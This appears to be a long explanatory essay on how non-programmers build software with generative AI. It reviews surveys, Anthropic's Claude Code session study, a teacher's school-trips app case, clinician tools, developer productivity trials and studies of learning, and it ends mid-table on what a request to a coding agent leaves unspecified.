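If making a program takes so much less work, people should make more of them. Sarkar called this the "generative shift hypothesis" in 2023. It predicts that generative AI will greatly widen what end-user programmers do, through "intensification, extensification, and acceleration", or roughly, more programming, for more kinds of task, done faster. Sarkar assumes the prediction will come true, without testing it, and asks whether people who can get programs by describing them would still have any reason to deal with code. The essay gives eight possible reasons.

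The simplest reason was that AI often got the code wrong. In one of Sarkar's examples, a user asked for the rows of a table with values below 40 and those with values above 53, and the model returned only the ones below 40. An agent of late 2026 would hardly ever make that mistake. Sarkar expected this reason to weaken but suspected that people would respond by asking for harder things. Sarkar also did not think that seeing the code would do much to protect users from errors, since end users already find code difficult and the tasks that a better model gets wrong will be the complicated ones.

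Code also lets people control how a program does its job, such as by telling it not to look up private data it doesn't need. A related reason to use code is agency, the feeling of making things happen oneself, which people can lose when a machine helps too much. In studies of assisted mouse pointing, users felt less in charge once the help passed a certain level, even though they still chose where the pointer ended up. Sarkar thought that better interfaces could provide both without code. Replit's advice to ask for a plan before building starts is a modest example.

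Three more reasons for users to work with code (explanation, debugging and trust) concern checking whether a program is right. A spreadsheet user who sees SUM in a formula knows what it does and can rely on Microsoft to have implemented it correctly, while an AI's description of its own code may be false. This seems to be the strongest argument for code, and it still holds with better models. But code helps only people who can read it, and far fewer people can read a web application's code than a SUM formula. Many end users also accept a program that is partly wrong if it saves them work, and correct its mistakes by hand.

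Knowing some programming also makes people aware of what they could automate. The receptionist has to realise that a computer could find double bookings before she can ask for a program that does this. An AI could suggest the idea, but only if it has information about how she spends her day.

Sarkar's last reason is that ordinary language may only seem informal, because users may have to write so precisely to get exactly what they want that prompting becomes a form of programming. Dijkstra would have expected this. Sarkar thought it more likely that people would choose how formal to be according to the situation, and that conventions would develop gradually, as they did in legal and scientific writing. So far models have become better at guessing what a loosely worded request means, which supports Sarkar's view for common kinds of program, but they are less likely to guess correctly about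 one clinic's habits.

### Problems that people can't describe in advance

Sometimes users don't know what to ask for. Fischer (2026), in *Mindsets, Cultures, and Technologies*, argues that people can't delegate ill-defined problems, to an AI or to anyone else, because they discover what the problem is while working on it. His main example is urban planning, where residents and officials want different things and every solution causes new difficulties. He thinks the people affected by such problems need software they can keep changing themselves.

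Fischer cites an interview with a geoscientist who spent about an hour a day writing software to analyse his own data. The scientist said a professional developer sitting next to him wouldn't have been much help, because his needs changed as the research progressed and he could never explain clearly what he wanted. He also said he wouldn't know whether a developer's program was right without looking at the code.

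A coding agent answers the first complaint better than a human developer did. It can revise a program ten times in an afternoon at little cost, and seeing each version may help the scientist decide what he wants, as happened with Scholastic's sales manager and his reports. The complaint about correctness still stands. The geoscientist could at least read code, because he had spent three months learning to program.

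Fischer contrasts his approach, in which people change a system step by step and think about each change, with vibe coding, in which an AI regenerates the code from a prompt. He worries that people will regenerate code instead of thinking about their changes, but accepts that nobody yet knows which approach suits which applications. The contrast may be too sharp. When the receptionist saw the vaccination session marked in red and corrected the rule, she was evaluating a design without working with any code. Fischer himself says the result depends on how people use the AI, and that someone who treats its output as a first draft will learn more than someone who accepts it as finished.

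He also thinks that end-user development needs a "culture of participation", in which people can see, criticise and reuse each other's changes. He found that urban planners didn't use the game SimCity because they couldn't add anything its designers hadn't thought of. His group built a tabletop system in which residents and planners could change the model together. Language models make it easier for an individual to take part, but colleagues can't build on a private conversation with an AI unless somebody provides a way to share it. In the offices that Nardi and Miller studied, a colleague who helped with a formula also learned how the spreadsheet worked. If people ask an agent instead, they'll get help sooner, but perhaps nobody else in the office will understand the result.

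Fischer supports his argument with case studies, the interview and two students' opposite reactions to a course he taught, none of which measures what people make with AI. Many useful programs also solve fairly well-defined problems, such as what to charge for a museum trip. Fischer concedes that not everyone wants to design software, and that people will see less need to understand a system if they can get acceptable results without understanding it. He also accepts that background knowledge, time, confidence and institutional support affect who can realistically take part. The geoscientist could spend an hour of every working day on his programs, but a receptionist with patients at the desk probably can't.

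## Which non-programmers build software with AI, and how often do they succeed?

Nobody has measured what share of people without programming training build software with AI. Companies publish figures about their own customers, and several surveys describe people who already build things, but both leave out everyone who never tried. Surveys of the general public include those people, though most cover AI use in general rather than making software with it.

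### People who already build

The most detailed survey comes from Zapier, which sells tools for connecting business applications. Gillespie (2026), in *34% of people shipping software using AI tools have no formal programming*, reports a May 2026 survey of 818 US workers who had built or deployed a working tool for their job in the past year with an AI coding tool such as Cursor, Claude Code or GitHub Copilot. Of these workers, 34% had never taken a college programming course or worked as a developer.

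Those 280 or so people most often made data analysis tools (41%), forms and surveys (39%) and chatbots (37%). About 30% went from an idea to a working tool in less than a day, 49% had finished at least four tools in the past year, and 56% had made something for customers or the public.

Some people in this group can probably program. People with no formal background may have learned Python from online videos, and 71% of the group used AI assistants inside existing coding tools, which people who can't read code have less reason to open. The screening question may also have missed people who use app builders such as Lovable, because it named tools that programmers favour.

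Just over half of the group (54%) said that most or all of their tools were still in use. But 92% had faced a major challenge, almost the same share as among people with formal training (90%). The most common challenges were bugs (38%), worries about security and privacy (37%) and wrong or unusable output (29%). These answers don't give a success rate, because the screening question would have excluded anyone who tried and never got a tool working.

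The 34% also can't show how common building is. It is the share of builders who have no programming background, whereas the share of people without that background who build is

$$P(\text{builds} \mid \text{no background}) = \frac{P(\text{no background} \mid \text{builds}) \times P(\text{builds})}{P(\text{no background})}$$

Zapier measured only the share of people building with AI who have no programming background, which was 34%. If 10% of all workers build with AI and 85% of all workers have no programming background, then $0.34 \times 0.10 / 0.85$, or 4%, of workers without that background build with AI. If only 1% of all workers build with AI, the figure is 0.4%, and Zapier would still have found 34%.

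A survey by the marketing technology newsletter chiefmartec has the same limitation, because all 302 respondents, who were marketing leaders at software companies, already used AI coding tools. The newsletter's author assumes that only a small percentage of marketers do. The respondents' teams mostly made things for internal use, such as automated workflows (57%) and connections between marketing systems and databases (50%). Only 17% built apps for customers, so Zapier's 56% may not hold for other groups of builders. For guidance, 53% turned to colleagues in IT or engineering, much as spreadsheet users used to ask the local expert.

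### Surveys of the general public

For its poll *AI Usage* (2026), YouGov asked 1,082 US adult citizens in April whether they had ever used AI for various tasks, showing each person 15 from a list of 23. Coding was the least common use, with 11% having used AI to help with it, compared with 60% who had used it to look up the answer to a question.

| Group | Have used AI to assist in coding |
|---|---|
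| Men | 15% |
| Women | 8% |
| Aged 18–29 | 23% |
| Aged 65 and over | 1% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 6% |
| Family income $50,000–100,000 | 11% |
| Family income over $100,000 | 23% |
| No college degree | 11% |
| College degree | 13% |

The 11% includes professional programmers, who are mostly men and mostly well paid, so they may account for much of the gaps by gender and income. The groups are also fairly small, with only 165 people in the top income group answering the coding question.

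Unequal access to chatbots doesn't seem to explain the gender gap. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), American men and women are equally likely to use ChatGPT, and employed men are only slightly more likely than employed women to use chatbots at work (40% against 35%). Access matters more among all adults, since Pew also found that 51% of US adults don't use chatbots at all.

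Richer people use AI more for most purposes. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports Census Bureau data from June 2025, in which household use rose from 40.2% among those with incomes under $25,000 to 76.7% among those with $150,000 or more. That gap is a little under double, compared with nearly fourfold for coding in YouGov's poll. Work may explain some of the difference, because people who use computers less at work have fewer files to sort and fewer reports to automate. Among employed people in that poll, 66% of those with family incomes over $100,000 said their work involved computers "a lot", against 31% of those under $50,000.

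European surveys are much bigger but provide no usable figure for builders. In 2025, 33% of people aged 16 to 74 told Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, that they had used generative AI in the previous three months. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) gives national figures from 17.8% in Romania to 48.4% in Denmark. Use also varies with income, and Trindade Pereira and Dumitru (2026), writing for Euronews, report that the richest households lead in 22 EU countries. But according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026), the question asked about creating "content like text, images, programming code, or videos", so the figures count people who made a birthday poem together with people who made a booking system.

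Many more people say they would like to build something. All About Cookies' *Vibe Coding Statistics*, a survey of 1,000 US adults, found that 59% had an idea for an app, tool or website they wanted to build, and 80% said they would build it if they didn't need to know how to code. The survey's partner was Base44, which sells an app builder that it promises people can use without knowing how to code. But 52% of people told YouGov they would not consider using AI to assist in coding. People may want an app but dislike the idea of "coding", even when an AI would do it.

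All About Cookies also found that fewer than one American in eight can code fluently. If seven-eighths of adults have no programming background, and YouGov's 11% is the share of adults who build with AI, Zapier's 34% implies that about 4% of adults without that background have built something with AI. This rough estimate could be well off in either direction. YouGov's figure includes people who only asked a chatbot to explain an error message, but it may leave out people who used an app builder and didn't think of it as coding. *The right tool for the right job* (2026), by the survey company EMI, found that 69% of its respondents did not use AI for coding help, which leaves 31% who might. The same calculation with 31% gives 12%, but EMI doesn't describe its sample well enough to show why its figure is nearly three times YouGov's.

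### How a model read 400,000 sessions

The main evidence on how well people do with AI coding tools is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a coding agent that people can use from a command line, a desktop app or the Claude website. The study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It excludes automated use and use inside other companies' programming tools.

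The 235,000 Claude Code users are a large but atypical group. According to Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report*, only about 5% of US adults use Claude, compared with 47% for ChatGPT, and only some Claude users use Claude Code. The users in the data averaged 1.7 sessions each, so the results describe individual sessions more than finished projects.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, classified each conversation transcript, and the researchers saw only the totals.

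The model inferred people's occupations from their file names, the documents they mentioned and the vocabulary they used. It was instructed not to treat coding as a sign that someone codes for a living, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts should count as a lawyer. The model could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software and data jobs formed the largest group, followed by business and finance; arts, design and media; management; and science.

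The model rated people's expertise separately for each task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based each rating on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python is an expert at a task because she states exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. Anthropic also describes a senior engineer who is a beginner when asking a first question about the programming language Rust.

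To measure success, the model first rated whether the user had achieved their goal fully, partly or not at all. "Verified success" required a rating of fully achieved and at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, the user saying that the result worked, or a commit (a change saved to the code's version history). The researchers dropped the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

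### What the study found

| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Produced code, software occupations | 34% | 89% |
| Produced code, other occupations | 29% | 88% |
| All, novice at the task | 15% | 77% |
| All, intermediate or above | 28–33% | 91–92% |
| Hit trouble, novice at the task | 4% | 60% |
| Hit trouble, expert at the task | 15% | about 80% |

Many sessions not counted in the verified success rate of 34% also ended well but left no hard evidence. The five-point gap between software and other occupations stayed about the same for seven months while both groups improved. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven points of the software group, and managers had a slightly higher rate than it did. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, or may just be more likely to say when they have got what they asked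 for.

Expertise at the task made a bigger difference, mostly between novices and people with a working knowledge of the subject. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a frustrated user, 19% of novices' sessions failed with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else's.

The model also listed the decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The clinic receptionist makes a planning decision when she decides to allow overlapping vaccination appointments. How the program stores the appointments is an execution decision, which she may never know about.

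Experts also got more work out of each request. A novice's message typically led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words.

### Does expertise really explain success?

Anthropic concludes that success depends on how well people understand their problem, "not whether they're trained in coding", but it states this more firmly than its data support.

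The comparison by occupation doesn't separate programmers from non-programmers, because "other occupations" includes the many biologists who write Python every week and marketing analysts who used to be developers. Lawyers who use a coding agent are also unusual in their profession, and those who tried it once and saw no use for it contribute very little to the data. The occupational figures seem to be simple shares that don't adjust for difficulty, so people outside software may have done as well partly because they attempted easier tasks. The 29% shows that people in many jobs can use the tool successfully, but not how a typical person who has never written code would do.

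The ratings of expertise mix knowledge of the problem with knowledge of programming. The accountant is rated an expert because she knows accounting, but the engineer is rated a beginner only because the programming language is new. In Anthropic's sample of an expert conversation, the user knows the code and its technical environment deeply. Some of the novices may therefore have done badly because they didn't understand software, which would make coding knowledge more important than Anthropic concludes.

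A more basic problem is that the same model reads both expertise and success from the same transcript. When a session goes wrong, the user may repeat vague complaints and Claude may correct them more often, and the model counts both as signs of a novice. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose expertise has no effect at all and 30 of every 100 sessions succeed. The model labels the user a novice in 10% of the successful sessions and 20% of the unsuccessful ones, simply because people look less capable when things go badly. That makes 3 successful "novices" and 14 unsuccessful ones:

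$$\frac{3}{3+14} \approx 18\% \qquad \frac{27}{27+56} \approx 33\%$$

"Novices" would then succeed 18% of the time and everyone else 33%, which is close to what Anthropic found.

Expertise surely has some real effect, because it would be strange if knowing what you want didn't help. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, by people with similar types of job, so experts don't look better just because they choose different work. For sessions that hit trouble, the comparison may understate the value of expertise, since experts tended to get stuck on harder problems. Anthropic also checked the model's labels against automatic records, and over 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code had changed some. But this check only confirms what kind of work people did, and a second model that reads the same transcript could misjudge a struggling user in the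 same way. A better test would be to rate people from their opening request alone, before anything has gone right or wrong. Experiments that measure people's skills beforehand avoid the problem.

"Verified success" can undercount or overcount non-programmers' successes. They rarely run test suites or make commits, so a good result may leave no hard evidence unless they say that it works. They may also say so too early. The receptionist's session could count as a verified success if she looked at this week's list, saw the right clashes in red and thanked Claude, even though the tool never checks rooms.

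Anthropic has an interest in showing that people in every job can use its product. That isn't a reason to dismiss its study, which also reports that novices get much less out of the tool. The study discloses most of its limits, including that Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. The closest evidence on that is what Zapier's respondents said about their own tools, but they were different people using mostly different products.

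### A school-trips app in Romanian

In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026), Cristina Mancas, a Bucharest primary school teacher with no background in software development, describes building an app to manage school trips. Her co-author, Christian Mancas, is a database specialist who had previously made whatever apps she needed.

She had some advantages over a complete beginner. She was skilled at using applications built with Microsoft Access, a database program, and had just finished an online Google course on AI. Her specification was also unusually thorough. It defined what makes a school, class or pupil unique, required classes to have between 10 and 27 pupils, and described the menus and reports. Christian Mancas added four technical requirements, such as how the database should link its tables.

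Google AI Studio, a service for building apps with Google's models, produced the app in about seven minutes. The specification and the app were both in Romanian, and Mancas and Mancas judged the app's language excellent. The app came with realistic sample data, including real Romanian schools and places to visit. When a teacher enrols pupils in a class, the app offers only those who are old enough and don't already have a class that year.

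The two of them then spent more than 24 hours testing it, and found many faults:

- The calendar control refuses birth dates before 2013, but a user can type in any date, including one in the future.
- After somebody corrects a birth date, the pupil's age doesn't change.
- In two of the queries, the column headings sit one place to the left of the data they describe.
- A query for pupils who owe money lists everyone who signed up for a trip.
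- Almost none of the lists are in alphabetical order.
- The app accepted a trip by a class of 2025 in the year 1.

The teacher had asked for an Access application but got a web app that imitated one, and she couldn't download and install it. Some other faults came from gaps in the specification. Mancas and Mancas had left out a rule against entering the same trip twice, to see whether the AI would add it, and it didn't. They also hadn't written that a trip must take place during the class's school year, because they thought this was obvious.

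Cristina Mancas tested how the app behaved. A teacher could find most of the faults this way, with some patience. Her co-author checked the database and its queries. He read the query code and traced the misplaced headings to an extra column of identification numbers. Mancas had no training in reading that code.

For comparison, he built an Access version from the same specification in about four hours. Including the 24 hours of testing, the AI version took longer. That comparison is a little unfair, because they were testing for a publication and his version would have needed testing too. Still, the seven minutes are a poor measure of the total effort. They wrote that the app looked "impressive" at first glance, and a less careful user could easily have stopped there and reported a success.

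### Tools that clinicians made for themselves

Smaller programs are easier to get right. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculator for eye clinics. Patients with some eye diseases need regular injections, and doctors adjust the gap between them, usually to between 4 and 16 weeks. Patients often come late or miss an appointment, so the doctor has to work out the actual time since the last injection. Few record systems do this automatically, and counting weeks on a calendar is slow and easy to get wrong.

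One clinician used a browser-based AI tool to build a date calculator in under 15 minutes. It has two date fields, the second prefilled with today's date, and shows the interval in weeks and days. It saves about 30 seconds per patient, so it makes up for the time spent building it after roughly 30 patients, which a busy clinic might see in a day or two. Its results are also easy to check against a calendar.

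The other, more ambitious example is the "Cataract Calendar", which won a hackathon at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Patients often need several kinds of eye drops after cataract surgery, on schedules that change from week to week, and electronic monitoring studies suggest they take only about half the doses. The calendar takes the date of the operation, which eye was treated and whether the patient has diabetes, then produces a month-by-month plan that a clinic can print. Its makers built the prototype with Lovable and gathered comments from patients, but they had not yet tested whether it helps people take their drops.

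Neither case is clear evidence about non-programmers. Ong and colleagues are early adopters with "a range of programming expertise", and someone reviewed the calculator's code by hand before anyone used it. Ong and colleagues recommend that clinicians learn some basic coding first, because beginners may feel confident in a program that nobody can maintain. They also chose examples that had worked, so we can't tell from these cases how many other clinicians gave up.

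Ong and colleagues sort clinicians' tools into three tiers according to what each tool is used for. For personal tools that involve no patient data and don't affect clinical decisions, such as the calculator, the maker's own testing is enough. For tools that a team uses to organise its work, a second person should review the logic and a named person should maintain the tool. Tools that patients use, that handle identifiable data or that could directly influence treatment need formal validation and approval by the institution. The receptionist's double-booking checker falls into the third tier because her appointment list contains patients' names, although it otherwise sounds much like a department's scheduling tool, which is one of their examples of the second tier.

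## Do beginners or experienced programmers gain more from AI?

Studies of programmers give conflicting answers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) found larger gains for less experienced developers, while *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) found gains only for experienced ones. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran two trials with experienced developers only. The first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that AI slowed them down. After the second, METR (2026) said that AI now probably speeds them up.

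| Study | Tool | Period | People | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, as autocomplete | 2022–2023 | 4,867 developers at three companies | Completed tasks per week | 26% more, with larger gains for newer and junior staff |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Any AI that writes Python | 2019–2024 | 100,097 US developers | Saved changes per quarter | 3.6% more overall, 6.2% for senior developers, no clear gain for early-career ones |
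| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February–June 2025 | 16 experienced developers | Time per task | 19% longer |
| METR | Newer tools, including agents | From August 2025 | 57 experienced developers | Time per task | 18% shorter for returning developers, 4% for new ones, both uncertain |

Everyone in these studies could already program, so they are only indirect evidence about people who can't.

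### Copilot at three companies

Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave GitHub Copilot to randomly chosen developers weeks or months before giving it to their colleagues. At the time, Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed. Cui and colleagues measured output mainly by counting pull requests, which are batches of proposed changes that other developers review before they become part of the main program.

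Many developers with access didn't use it. At Microsoft only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and it took reminders the following February to raise this to 42.5%. Comparing users with non-users could be misleading, because the developers who try a new tool first may be more productive anyway. Cui and colleagues instead compared everyone who had been offered Copilot with everyone who hadn't, then scaled up the difference to allow for those who never used it:

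$$\text{effect of using Copilot} = \frac{\text{difference in output between the groups}}{\text{difference in the share who use Copilot}}$$

If the group with access completed 10% more pull requests, and 40% of that group used Copilot while nobody else did, the effect on users would be $0.10/0.40$, or 25%. Dividing this way also magnifies random variation, and developers' output varies a lot from week to week. The 95% confidence interval around the 26% average therefore runs from about 6% to 46%. Of the three experiments, only Microsoft's had a statistically significant result for pull requests, and it has nearly two-thirds of the weight in the average. Accenture abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. Including it would lower the average to 21%.

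The comparison by experience comes only from Microsoft. *Copilot's impact on productivity*, a newsletter from DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, reports that output rose by 27% to 39% among more recent hires, depending on the measure, and by 8% to 13% among longer-serving staff. The increases were 21% to 40% for junior developers and 7% to 16% for senior ones. Cui and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive". An engineer with fifteen years' experience who had just joined Microsoft would count as a recent hire, so part of the recent hires' gain may have come from help with unfamiliar code. Unfamiliar code is less likely to explain the difference by job level.

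### AI-written code on GitHub

In an observational study, Daniotti and colleagues analysed over 30 million commits by 160,097 developers in six countries to Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI-written code isn't labelled there, so they trained a classifier to recognise it.

Their examples of human code were mostly functions (self-contained blocks of code) from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. They asked one language model to describe each function in English and a different model to write a new function from the description. Because the human and AI versions did the same job, the classifier had to learn differences in style. Given one function of each kind, it rates the AI one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

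By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for those who had been on the site longest.

To estimate the effect on output, Daniotti and colleagues compared each developer with the same developer in other quarters. Their model has roughly this form:

$$\text{output}_{it} = \beta a_{it} + \mu_i + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

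Here $a_{it}$ is the share of developer $i$'s code in quarter $t$ that AI wrote. The term $\mu_i$ covers whatever stays the same about that developer, such as talent, and $\gamma_t$ covers whatever affects everyone in that quarter. The last term is random variation. The coefficient of interest, $\beta$, measures how much more people produce in quarters when they use more AI. Suppose a developer makes 40 commits in a quarter without AI and 44 in a later quarter with it. If everyone's commits rose by 6% over the same time, AI could explain only about 4 percentage points of the 10% increase.

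The comparison can't rule out other changes in a developer's circumstances. Somebody who starts a new project may use more AI and also make more commits, without the AI causing the increase. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't ideal for establishing causes. Reassuringly, they found that in the years before AI coding tools, when everything the classifier labelled as AI was a mistake, its labels didn't predict how much people produced. The classifier's mistakes probably make the estimated effect too small.

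Early-career developers may still have gained from AI, even though the data show no statistically significant gain for them. The data end in 2024, before coding agents spread, so they mostly reflect autocomplete and code from chatbots.

### METR's two trials

In METR's 2025 trial, 16 developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

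Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons. The developers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, which the AI of the time handled poorly. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising to other settings or to future models.

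That warning was justified, because the tools improved quickly. METR's follow-up included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Both estimates in the table have confidence intervals that include zero change, and METR considers them unreliable because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were often missing. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, including one who held back tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

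In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two, which saves 20% overall. If the developer leaves those two out of a trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This fits METR's explanation, although the reanalysis can't include tasks that nobody submitted.

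Later estimates are much higher but less direct. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR suspects that these answers are too high. Its own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, gave the lowest estimates. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. Even if these estimates are too high, the 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest.

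### Why the results differ

Some of the gap between 26% and 3.6% comes from how the studies measured output. Daniotti and colleagues counted commits, and in the company experiments commits rose only 14%, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect. Cui and colleagues also compared developers before and after they adopted Copilot, a method closer to Daniotti's, and found that commits rose 7%. In addition, the 3.6% is the effect of having AI write 29% of one's code, not of adopting a tool.

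The kind of work matters too. Microsoft's developers had colleagues waiting for their work, while many people on GitHub choose their own projects and can stop when they like. A student who uses AI to finish a hobby project in half the time may spend the time saved away from the computer and make no more commits than before. A professional who uses GitHub for work is more likely to start the next task. This could explain why beginners on GitHub used more AI without producing more, though Daniotti and colleagues suggest instead that senior developers are quicker to understand AI's code and find its mistakes.

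In laboratory experiments, researchers usually set a short, self-contained task. Becker and colleagues cite one in which developers built a very basic web server 56% faster with AI. Such a task requires no knowledge of an existing program, whereas METR's developers had years of knowledge about the programs they worked on, which the AI lacked.

Autocomplete and agents may also help different people. Autocomplete supplies the next few lines, which a senior developer often knows already and a junior might have to look up. An agent takes on a whole task, so its user spends more time deciding what to ask for and judging the result. Experience may help more with that work, but agents catch more of their own mistakes, which could help beginners most. METR's trials can't settle this because they included no beginners.

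None of these studies measures code quality well. At Microsoft, reviewers approved about 10% more of the pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, which suggests that quality didn't suffer. But at Accenture, attempts to build the program succeeded 17% less often.

Gains for beginners can also create work for others. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu and Poonacha K., 2025) examined open-source projects after Copilot's introduction. Output rose, mainly because less experienced contributors produced more, but their code needed more rework to meet the projects' standards. The core developers reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own output fell by 19%. Counting only each person's contributions would show beginners gaining and experts losing, but would miss the time experts spent fixing beginners' code.

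### Junior programmers and non-programmers

Cui's result doesn't show that people with no programming experience gain the most. A junior developer at Microsoft has passed a hiring process, can read a suggestion before accepting it, and has colleagues who review the finished code. The clinic receptionist has none of these advantages, and she couldn't have used the Copilot of 2022 because it completed code that somebody had already started to write.

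It would be just as misleading to extend Daniotti's result, that less experienced programmers gain less, and conclude that the receptionist gains nothing. With an agent, she can now have a working tool that she couldn't have made before. A junior developer who goes from ten pull requests to thirteen produces 30% more, but the receptionist's gain can't be expressed as a percentage because she starts from zero. Anthropic's study of Claude Code comes closer to what matters for her, despite its limits, because it measured whether sessions succeeded.

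Experienced programmers can also choose how much to rely on AI, because they can write the difficult part themselves if an agent fails. Non-programmers can only ask the agent again, ask somebody else or give up, so a small improvement in its reliability could matter more to them than to experienced programmers.

### Does using AI teach people to program?

The gap between beginners and experts would matter less if people learned to program by using AI. But experiments so far suggest that people learn less when AI does the work than when they do it by hand.

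Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to complete a learning task with or without AI, then tested them all without it. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the AI users scored 17% lower on the test and weren't significantly faster at the task. The difference in scores was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had worked without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. The people who delegated the work to AI scored lowest, but they chose how to use it, so they may have been weaker or less interested to begin with.

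In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT averaged 0.89 out of 1 on a coding assessment, against 0.69 for students without AI. But they scored lower on a recall test right after handing in their work, 0.41 against 0.53. Among the ChatGPT users, 48% could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 85% of the others. On a later test, 41% of the ChatGPT users couldn't recall any line, against 4% of the others. Students who remember so little of a program probably haven't thought about it much, though remembering a line isn't the same as understanding it, and a programmer can always look it up.

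*More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding more directly. The 69 participants were 47 computer science students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did one task with AI and one without, in varying order, and had up to 75 minutes per task. The tasks included adding features to a game and building a program to manage a gift list. An OpenAI model then wrote questions about each person's own code, such as where the code calculates the length of a game, and the researchers removed trivial or unclear ones. Participants could look at their code while answering but couldn't use AI.

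With AI, participants built much more but understood their code a little less. The median completeness of their work rose from 35 to 84 out of 100, while the median share of questions about their code that they answered correctly fell from 100% to 87.5%. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1 to 11).

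Results varied widely around the average. Bachelor's students answered 82% of questions correctly with AI and 85% without. Master's students who wrote a set of tests for an existing program averaged 55% with AI and 93% without. AI helped more with this task than with any other, and several students may have submitted nearly complete work without having to think it through. But only 12 students did this task, some with AI and some without, so the exact figures mean little.

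The experiment may also understate the loss. Many people got every question right without AI, so the test couldn't measure how much better they understood their code. Martin-Lopez and colleagues had to exclude eight people who hadn't written enough code to ask about, and these people may have struggled most.

Coding agents could widen the gap between finishing a program and understanding it, because they leave people less to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that agents improved productivity but harmed understanding. Participants recreated a program and then had to extend it, and only 16% had expected the second task. People who make software for themselves are often surprised in the same way months later, when their tool needs to change.

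Teaching can reduce the harm. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (Alimena, 2026) cites a review of 72 studies of computing education, which found that students often complete more with AI but understand less, and that AI can help with explanation and debugging when teachers structure its use. In a seven-week randomised trial of 124 students, also cited by Alimena, those who used AI in a structured way learned programming logic better than those who used it without guidance. A teacher might ask students to predict what a program will do before they consult the AI, or to find errors planted in the program. Companies that sell app builders have little reason to ask this of their customers, most of whom want to avoid programming.

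Many non-programmers, though, would never have programmed by hand, so that is the wrong comparison for them. The receptionist was never going to spend 40 hours learning Python, so anything she learns from using an agent is a gain. She might learn that a program needs a rule for appointments with no end time, even if she never learns to write that rule. Spreadsheet users learned gradually in a similar way, but they could see their formulas and copy a colleague's. These experiments can't show how much people learn from an agent that hides the code, because none compared people using such an agent with similar people who did no programming.

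## What skills does it take to tell an AI what to build?

People who never learn to program still have to tell a coding agent what to make. Knowing which facts the agent needs is harder than writing a request, because a request that sounds complete to its writer can leave many decisions open.

### One request and the decisions it leaves open

Suppose the clinic receptionist next asks for "an app that offers cancelled appointments to people on our waiting list". Somebody has to settle each of these questions, and if she doesn't, the agent will:

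| Question | What an agent might choose | What the receptionist knows |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the first offer? | Whoever has waited longest | Urgent referrals go first |
| Does the length of the slot matter? | No | New patients need 30 minutes, and most slots last 10 |
| What if two people accept? | The first gets it, and the second sees an apology | Nothing to add |
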